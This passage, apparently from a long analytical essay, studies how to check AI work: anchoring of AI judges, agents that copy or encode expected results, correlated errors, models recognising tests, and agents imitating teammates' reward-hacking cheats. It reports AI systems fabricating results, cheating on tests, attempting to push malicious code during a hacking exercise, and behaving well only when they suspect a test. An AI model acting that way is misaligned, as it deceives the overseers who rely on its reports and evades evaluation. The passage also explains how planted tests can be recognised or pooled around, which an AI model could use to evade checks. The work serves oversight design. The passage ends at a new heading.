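1. The organisers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
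2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff returned without notice to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned bonuses for accuracy, which the organisers judged by comparing their readings with the rechecks.

The researchers also had independent measurements from plants under the old system. Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors had passed nearly nine out of ten of the plants that broke the limit. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest measurement errors would not produce.

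Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, which suggests they had relied on the false reports. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend simply on finding more honest people. It also means that an auditor's good record in one setting was little help in predicting their behavior in the other.

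The experiment can't separate the effect of the surprise rechecks from that of the other changes, because every plant in the reformed system had random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. Random assignment and central payment would probably have helped without any rechecks, because an auditor no longer gained anything by pleasing the plant. The bonuses were based on the recheck results, so they required rechecks. To isolate the effect of the rechecks, the researchers would have needed another group of plants that chose and paid their own auditors as before but faced surprise rechecks. The results therefore support the whole package, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer hid some tests and left the checker's incentives to cover for the claimant in place.

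Surprise rechecks have an important advantage over planted tests. The smokestack is real, so the auditor has nothing fake to recognise, and nobody decides whether to repeat a reading until the auditor has submitted it. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has a one-in-five chance of a recheck, the chance that none is rechecked is about 11%. Cankaya's proposed spot checks of AI data centres work on the same principle.

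A recheck requires someone who can find the right answer and has no reason to hide it, whereas the organiser of a planted test knows the answer from the start. In Gujarat, a competent engineer with the right instruments could measure the smoke again, but emissions vary from day to day, so a single discrepancy would not prove dishonesty. Rechecking a complicated program that a monitor has approved may take an expert days, and the expert may miss the flaw too.

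### When workers pool what they know about hidden questions

Houston's two drug analysts discovered a test by comparing notes. The same can happen on a much larger scale among online workers, whom companies pay to do small tasks such as labeling images and judging search results. Companies check the quality of the work by mixing in planted tests, which they call "gold questions". These take effort to prepare, so companies tend to reuse them.

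Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that this repetition can reveal which questions are tests. If workers share which questions they have seen, the ones that keep coming up are probably the tests. The researchers built a system that pooled this information and tried it on data from a real crowdsourcing platform. It could identify likely gold questions even when the company varied them in several ways.

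This shows that such pooling is feasible but not that it is common. Online workers do exchange advice about tasks and employers, but the researchers built their system themselves, and a group that built one to cheat would have little reason to disclose it. As with the discoveries in Houston, the cases that come to light are probably the less harmful ones.

An invented example illustrates how much pooling could weaken the tests. A company has 10,000 real questions, wants three workers to answer each, and puts one gold question on every page with nine real ones. If it has 100 gold questions, each will appear about 33 times. Suppose a tenth of the workers share what they see. When one of them meets a gold question near the end of the job, there is about a 97% chance that another member of the group has already seen it, compared with 19% for a real question.

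The member can therefore answer familiar questions carefully and rush through the unfamiliar ones. Without the shared information, any question would have a one in ten chance of being a test, but for an unfamiliar question the chance is only about one in 200. Unfamiliarity is a cue in the sense of the earlier formula, with an L of about 24, and no member of the group needs to be good at spotting fakes.

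In a later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Checco and colleagues gave workers signals about which questions were probably tests. The workers spent more time on those questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This is reassuring about ordinary workers who happen to learn which questions are tests, but it is much weaker evidence about people who join a group to avoid the work.

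The company can remove the cue by showing each gold question no more often than a real one. In the example, each could appear only three times, so the company would need about 1,100 gold questions instead of 100. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011) proposed having a computer introduce known errors into items with known correct answers, which produces many new tests with little manual work. Checco and colleagues found that computer-generated questions did not fully protect against pooling, presumably because questions made by the same method still resemble one another. A company would therefore have to vary the method as well as the questions, or recheck a random sample of real answers after the workers have submitted them.

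## Experiments on AI checkers that are shown the expected answer

Researchers can measure deference in an AI model by giving it the same item with and without the expected answer. Most such experiments study "judges", monitors that score another model's answers or mark them right or wrong.

### An earlier verdict in the prompt

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories and code reviews, from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge was given only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it was also told that the text was a revision and given an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from scores below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

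Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

The effect was weakest for code reviews, at about 0.05 points, though the experiment included only five of them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a judge may be harder to sway when it can reach its verdict with a narrow test, such as running a program. A judge that must choose which evidence to examine may stop as soon as it finds weak support for the verdict it expects.

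Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a commercial compliance system, which people had already classified. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it could not see the old label and 11.3% when it could. Of 167 messages that it classified correctly on its own, it switched 17 to a wrong label when the prompt presented that label as an earlier verdict.

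A warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages. But in a test with one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Telling the model to work through the criteria step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Removing the earlier verdict is therefore safer than asking the judge to disregard it.

Judges also respond to claims about who wrote or endorsed an answer. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini compared pairs of texts with invented labels. They tended to favour texts labelled as written by an expert, then a human, then an AI model, then an unknown author. On a set of creative writing, swapping the labels shifted verdicts by up to 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found a similar hierarchy when it attributed suggested answers to people at four levels of expertise.

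### When the reference answer is wrong

Developers often give a judge a reference answer to grade against. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and tested whether 13 judges still followed them. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o followed the false reference only 49.8% of the time. It often rejected answers that matched the reference, apparently because they conflicted with its own knowledge. GPT-5 followed the false reference 95.3% of the time.

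Lee and colleagues count following the reference as accuracy, which makes sense if a trusted examiner wrote the reference. If an untrusted claimant wrote it, and the judge follows it as closely as GPT-5 does, the claimant effectively decides the verdict. Some prompts require the judge to follow the reference. One in *VerifyBench* (2025) includes the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself". A judge that follows this instruction only compares two answers, so a verdict of "correct" shows only that they match.

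### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

A judge's written reasoning may not reveal that it deferred to the expected answer. In an early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Models followed the cues but didn't mention them in their explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also often used a hint without mentioning it.

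*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical design. The researchers record the model's answer to a question, then ask the question again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning reveals the hint's influence.

The results for judges are discouraging. In *The Silent Judge*, the labels changed many verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned them. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) falsely told judges that most people favoured a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, became much less accurate on questions of human preference. Its written reasoning typically began with an independent assessment, then changed the criteria until they fitted the majority view. On factual questions, however, reasoning models resisted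 the false majority better than ordinary models did. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more open about hints than ordinary models, though the study tested only one kind of hint.

An AI checker that can see the expected answer can fabricate its work by reasoning backwards from that answer. Suppose a re-executor has to calculate an average and can see that the claimant reported 41.7. It can write a plausible calculation and choose intermediate figures that produce 41.7, regardless of the data. A developer can test for this by changing the claimed figure to 43.2 and leaving the data alone. If the calculation now ends in 43.2, the re-executor did not calculate the average from the data.

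A checker's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence that it fabricated its explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful to the model's reasoning. Similarly, a person who takes a colleague's tip may give real reasons for agreeing with it without mentioning the tip. To learn whether a checker is independent, a developer should therefore measure how often the hint changes its verdict, whether or not its explanation mentions the hint.

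### Agents that can see the result they should reproduce

Several research groups have asked AI agents to reproduce published findings, which makes the agents re-executors. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and set them 221 tasks. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, so an honest agent had to report that it could not reproduce the result. Each agent tried every task three times:

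| What the agent received | Claude Code's correct answers on impossible tasks | Codex's correct answers on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| The published paper as well | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The paper and an instruction to look for the closest match | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When Claude Code could see the paper, it got 11 of its 30 attempts wrong, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agents tended to take the expected figure from the text. Telling the agents to look for the closest match made Codex much worse but seems to have made little further difference to Claude Code. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but this is the most direct evidence that hiding the expected answer prevents fabrication by an AI re-executor, because the same agents attempted the same tasks with and without the answer.

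Baek and Pradel (2026) began hiding results after they caught agents copying them. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, they asked agents to write scripts that would regenerate tables from software engineering papers. When an agent could see the finished table, it sometimes copied the numbers straight into its script. One agent disguised the numbers by encoding them, and its script decoded them when it ran.

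Baek and Pradel then replaced the digits in the table with question marks, but agents found the numbers elsewhere. Of 30 scripts with copied results that they examined, 12 used results files supplied with the paper's code, seven took the numbers from the paper's PDF, and seven used the saved output of notebooks. Three agents worked the numbers out from the surrounding text, and one downloaded a preprint. Even with the digits masked, 21 of 60 scripts copied their results. Adding an AI judge that inspected how each script obtained its numbers reduced this to two. Baek and Pradel did not run the full system with the digits visible, so their experiment does not show how much copying the masking prevented.

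In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), agents received the data, a description of the methods and blank tables, but neither the paper nor its code. In early versions of the experiment that left the results visible, agents often copied them. With the results hidden, 91% of the best agent's coefficients had the same sign as in the original paper, compared with the 68% that always guessing "positive" would have achieved.

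An AI reviewer then looked for numbers that agents had typed in without calculating them. It cleared 293 of 335 runs, and the other 42 earned somewhat lower grades for accuracy. This would be expected if agents that invent numbers can no longer see the expected answers, though difficult papers may have caused both the shortcuts and the lower grades.

Estimates of how often agents fabricate results vary widely. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) found fabrication in only three runs across 15 reproduced papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark of AI research in which about 80% of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalid results. It adds that some wrong numbers are misattributed, meaning the agent produced them but reported them for the wrong experiment.

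Honest reruns also often fail to reproduce the reported result. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four agents fully recovered the reported figure only 15% to 27% of the time when they had to retrain a machine-learning model. A mismatch on such a task is therefore weak evidence against the claimant, and a checker whose reruns match every time is suspicious.

An expected conclusion can influence an agent even when there is no figure to copy. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. Newer agents may resist this better. In one example from *Inference after coding agents* (2026), 13 of 20 runs with a prompt favouring immigration still led with an analysis that found negative effects, compared with 11 of 20 runs with the opposite prompt. However, the agents favoured statistically significant results. *AI Coding Agents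 in Social Science* (2026) asked two agents to look for the analysis that best fitted a hypothesis. One changed its written verdicts without clearly changing its estimates. This is a good reason for a comparator to compare figures instead of conclusions.

### What a checker loses without the answer

In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, seeing the paper raised accuracy across all 221 tasks from 93.4% to 94.5% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 65.4% for Codex. Codex also produced an answer more often, probably because the paper helped it understand how the files fitted together. But an agent that copies the published result also scores as correct, so actual reproduction may have improved less.

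Even partial information about the answer can help an agent reproduce it. Baek and Pradel's system runs each script and tells the agent about any errors and which cells of the table match. Agents reproduced 44 of 60 tables with this feedback and 27 without it. In one case, an agent learned from the feedback that its p-values (a measure of statistical significance) were wrong. It found that the paper had adjusted them for multiple comparisons but the published code had recorded the unadjusted ones, so it added the adjustment and matched the table. This is useful to someone who wants a working script, but an independent checker would have stopped at the mismatch and reported that the paper and its code disagreed.

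Good references also help judges. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, who found that judges give too much credit without a reference and agree better with human raters when they have one. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats its comparison of judges with and without references as a best case, because all its references are trustworthy.

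Seeing a claim doesn't always mislead an AI checker. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted 25 false results that appeared consistently in a report, its results file and its log. A program that checked whether the numbers matched found none of them. An AI auditor flagged 23 and gave a sound reason for 21. Hiding the results from the auditor would also have hidden the evidence that something was wrong.

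### Answering first and seeing the reference second

A checker that answers the question before seeing the reference answer can get some of the reference's benefit without deferring to it. This is a stricter version of the sequential unmasking that forensic examiners use.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used school mathematics problems to train a small Qwen3 model to produce answers that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The judge came to accept 94% of the answers, although only 20% were correct. When Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself while it could see the proposed answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers.

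The judge could solve about 93% of these problems, so it could have rejected most of the wrong answers. It could still see the proposed answer when it committed to its own. Committing first therefore mattered more here than hiding the answer, at least for a judge that wasn't trying to cheat.

Zhou also notes that if the judge answers independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its rate of accepting wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems.

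Gozel's experiment shows what happens when the judge's own answer is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, and a search repeatedly kept the highest-scoring ones. Gozel then counted programs that scored well but failed hidden tests, in two runs of 96 programs each:

| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
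| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge quoted the faulty line and praised it. Having the judge write its own program first solved the problem because that program was correct. On the second task, the judge's program accepted inputs that it should have rejected, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. Two other tasks were too easy to reveal a difference, so the evidence comes from only two small tasks.

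A developer can check in advance whether the method is likely to help by having the judge solve some sample tasks and running hidden tests on its solutions. This cost pennies in Gozel's experiment. Yet none of the 24 relevant judge configurations Gozel examined in popular software made the judge answer first.

### When two models make the same mistake

Hiding the claimant's answer until the checker has committed to its own can keep the checker from being influenced by it, but the two may still make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.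 The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Suppose a claimant answers 10,000 four-option questions and gets 1,000 wrong. A re-executor that cannot see the claimant's answers also gets 1,000 wrong, and a comparator accepts every answer on which the two agree.

If their errors are independent, the re-executor gets 100 of the claimant's 1,000 wrong questions wrong too. If it then picks among the three wrong options at random, it repeats about 33 of the claimant's mistakes. The two also agree on 8,100 correct answers, so only about 0.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. The other rows make their errors more alike:

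| How alike their errors are | Claimant's mistakes that the re-executor repeats | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong options | 33 | 0.4% |
| Independent errors, same wrong option 87% of the time | 87 | 1.1% |
| Re-executor fails on half of the claimant's wrong questions, same option 87% of the time | 435 | 4.9% |
| Identical errors | 1,000 | 10% |

The blinding is perfect in every row. The second opinion cuts the error rate about 25-fold when errors are independent, but only halves it in the third row. On yes/no questions, two wrong answers always match, so shared difficulties make the second opinion even less useful.

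The figure of one half in the third row is invented, but real overlap can be higher. In the compliance experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the older model on 66% of the messages that model had misclassified, even when it could not see the old label. Showing it the label raised this to 82%. Most of the repeated mistakes would therefore have occurred even with perfect blinding. Some of the messages may have been hard to classify.

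Using several judges does not necessarily help. Zhou took answers from a model that had learned to get the Qwen3 judge's approval and gave them to judges from three model families, accepting an answer only if all three approved. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. It would have accepted about 47% even if the judges' errors had been independent, so the main problem was that each judge often accepted wrong answers.

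Judges may also favour models like themselves. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write scientific code, then had both Haiku and a GPT model from another company audit it. After eight readings, the GPT auditor had flagged 73% of the faulty code and 36% of the correct code. Haiku had flagged about 26% and 18%, so it could barely distinguish its own faulty code from its correct code. Haiku may overlook the same errors when auditing as when writing, or it may just be a weaker auditor.

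Kohler and colleagues tested for favouritism more directly by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decide whether errors in 334 cases were the fault of the agent that produced them. Claude found the agent at fault in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. The gap was about two percentage points larger for the work of GPT models than for other work, with an uncertainty range of −9 to 14 points. This does not clearly show that GPT-5.4 favoured its own family, but the sample was too small to rule it out.

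A re-executor from a different developer is still likely to give a better second opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models' errors overlapped substantially more when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture. It also found more overlap between more accurate models, so the benefit of choosing a different developer may shrink as models improve.

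## Experiments on test recognition and collusion among AI models

Using a checker from another developer may reduce shared mistakes, but a dishonest checker can still defeat planted tests if it can recognize them. Staff at Houston's crime laboratory spotted mock cases from clues such as unusually neat handwriting, and a language model may notice much subtler clues.

### How well models tell tests from real use

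Researchers have mostly measured test recognition by asking models directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with tools.

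Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 models with a new set of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for its Claude Opus 4.6, which has since had several successors. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These scores depend partly on how researchers run the test. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the ones that worked best for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. All the models also tended to classify transcripts written by Claude as real use, so the results depend on how many of the transcripts Claude wrote. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested, and a colluding monitor would have good reason to hide its ability to recognise tests.

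An AUROC of 0.89 would be a serious problem for planted tests. Suppose a monitor scores each flaw for how real it looks, and the scores of real and planted flaws follow bell curves of equal width. A score reached by only a tenth of real flaws would then be nearly 80 times as common among real flaws as among planted ones. In the earlier odds calculation, with 100 planted flaws for every real one, such a score raises the chance that a flaw is real from 1% to about 44%. But many of the evaluations Li and colleagues used were short exam-style questions, which look little like ordinary work. A flaw planted in a real program could be much harder to recognise as a test.

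Developers can also make tests harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models studied could reliably distinguish from real use. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that OpenAI found models recognized tests far less often in evaluations based on production data than in its usual tests before release. A developer could similarly add flaws to programs from a monitor's ordinary workload, so that only the flaws are artificial.

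### When good behaviour in a test is weak evidence

Developers now sometimes distrust their own test results because models recognise the tests. Anthropic left out the full results of one set of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes. It explained that the tests used only three basic scenarios and that the model often remarked in all of them that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025).

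The same problem affected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo found that the model recognised tests more often, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

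### UK AISI's replays of the July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project while reasoning that the stranger was simulated.

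UK AISI published its follow-up experiments in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' private reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated:

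| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Runs in which the model stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attempted an attack, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which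 explanation is right.

An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. One model misbehaves 3% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test. A second model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 60% of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 95% of test runs, so both models misbehave in 3% of test runs. In real use, if neither suspects a test, the second misbehaves 20 times as often as the first.

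Researchers could try to separate the two by looking only at runs in which the model did not mention a test. If it mentions one in 95% of 300 runs, only 15 remain. Even if the model behaves well in all 15, its true rate of misbehaviour in such runs could plausibly be as high as 18%. The model may also have recognised the test in some of the 15 without saying so.

The models' stated reasons don't settle the question either. When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. That could reflect better values, but a model trying to pass an alignment test might write the same thing. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles instead, so its 0% is less reassuring.

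Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may conclude that nobody will get hurt. In OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authorised scope, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's exercises, however, Astra attempted more than four times as many attacks as Sol. The two tests differ in many ways, but Astra nearly always stated that the results in UK AISI's exercises were fabricated, and this suspicion may have made it more willing to attack.

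Models can also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. A monitor that makes this mistake might handle real work as carefully as it handles tests, or it might decide that its verdict has no consequences.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six open models on pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used the difference to classify other prompts. In at least one layer of each model, it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign that the model knew it was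 being tested.

The internal signal also predicted poorly which answers would mention a test, doing no better than a random signal for most of the models. A developer who searches a monitor's reasoning for the word "test" may therefore miss many cases where the monitor recognized one.

Digital Applied (2026), summarising an Anthropic system card, reports that in training on coding tasks where cheating was a high risk, a model showed hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of episodes but almost never mentioned it. This awareness changed how the model described its code, for example by making it hedge more, but did not change the code itself.

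To find out whether recognising a test causes good behaviour, researchers have to change what a model believes without changing the task, which they can do by giving it different information. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July incident from an edited summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, adding up to 16 details that suggested or stated that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added details, the model more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack just as often, including in every run with all 16 details. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

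So correcting Mythos 5's stated belief did not correct its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model engaged in motivated reasoning, accepting whatever conclusion let it finish the task. This is another reason not to judge a checker by what it says it would do.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to weaken the signals associated with being tested. Longterm Wiki describes an experiment in which Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the version of the experiment, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of the model's good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test. The model still behaved well in most runs, but it may have recognised some tests without mentioning them, so the rate of misaligned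 behaviour in real use could be higher than 9%.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that in a similar experiment on that model, weakening the signals made it more willing to cooperate with human misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. If this holds for checkers, a monitor could follow the same policy on deception whether or not it suspects a test, but one system card is weak evidence to rely on.

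These interventions can affect more than a model's belief that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes along their test signal made some models return empty or degenerate answers. When a model misbehaves after such a change, the intervention may also have damaged its judgement.

Training can change both how a model behaves and how often it recognises tests. Longterm Wiki reports that training OpenAI's o3 model not to scheme reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, while test awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That 2.2-percentage-point rise is too small to explain the 12.6-point fall, unless the model recognised many more tests than the researchers detected.

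### Do models favour or help one another?

Favouritism towards other models could lead a monitor to misuse its ability to recognise tests. Anthropic tested for favouritism by telling Claude models that Claude had written the transcripts they were rating. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Kohler and colleagues likewise found no clear favouritism when GPT-5.4 judged errors by models from its own family.

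A small average bias rarely changes a verdict, except on borderline work. But a monitor could also have a small average bias if it rated nearly everything fairly and was heavily biased on a few important items. Those items would matter most to a developer worried about sabotage.

There is some evidence that agents may seek out partners without being asked when they have a way to reach them. 吕 (2026), in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, reports that during UK AISI's July tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, even though they were supposed to work independently.

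### Vaid's experiments on copying a teammate's cheat

Models can also spread bad behaviour by imitation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. About four fifths of the agents ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

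Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent broke the rules to make its code pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic system labelled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty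 record without the sentence.

In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some problems may simply have tempted more agents than others. Vaid therefore also planted records with a chosen number of accepted cheats, which gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Agents that cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | After seeing one | After seeing three |
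|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. Opus 5.5 may also have recognized that it was being tested, since it often suspected an alignment test in UK AISI's replays.

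Labelling a cheat as rejected made agents less likely to copy it, but many still did. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced the share of agents that copied it from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated, nearly always after seeing it labelled as rejected.

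Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. It also shows agents a method that works, which better explains why some agents copied rejected cheats.

The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%.

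Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Over the next few rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

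Warnings worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that imitation can happen, but they don't show how often it starts in ordinary use.

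### Letting checkers see one another's verdicts

Vaid's agents were writing code, not judging it, so the results apply to checkers only by analogy. A monitor can write "fine" without seeing an example, so any copying would have to come from the impression that passing doubtful work is allowed. The results still give a developer reason to worry about letting monitors see, in a shared record, that others passed doubtful work and that the system accepted their verdicts.

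Sharing verdicts could remove much of the benefit of extra monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss 1 flaw in 1,000. Now suppose the second and third monitors see the first one's verdict, and each repeats half of its misses. All three then miss 25 flaws in 1,000. The developer would still see three matching verdicts and might take them for three independent opinions.

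A developer can avoid this by having each monitor commit to its verdict before it sees any others. Keeping the monitors apart permanently would prevent them from warning each other. Once all have committed, the developer could show them any specific flaw that one of them reported, such as an input that makes the program fail, and ask them to examine it. The developer should keep the first verdicts so that later changes don't hide how many monitors missed the flaw.

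A monitor could copy another's "fine" without realising that the program contains a flaw, so imitation alone is not collusion. Vaid's agents cheated to get their own work accepted, and their teammates gained nothing from the cheating. The number of agents that copied the cheating method hardly changed when the cheating agent endorsed it in the chat, going from 54 of 84 to 53.

### Would separate AI systems collude?

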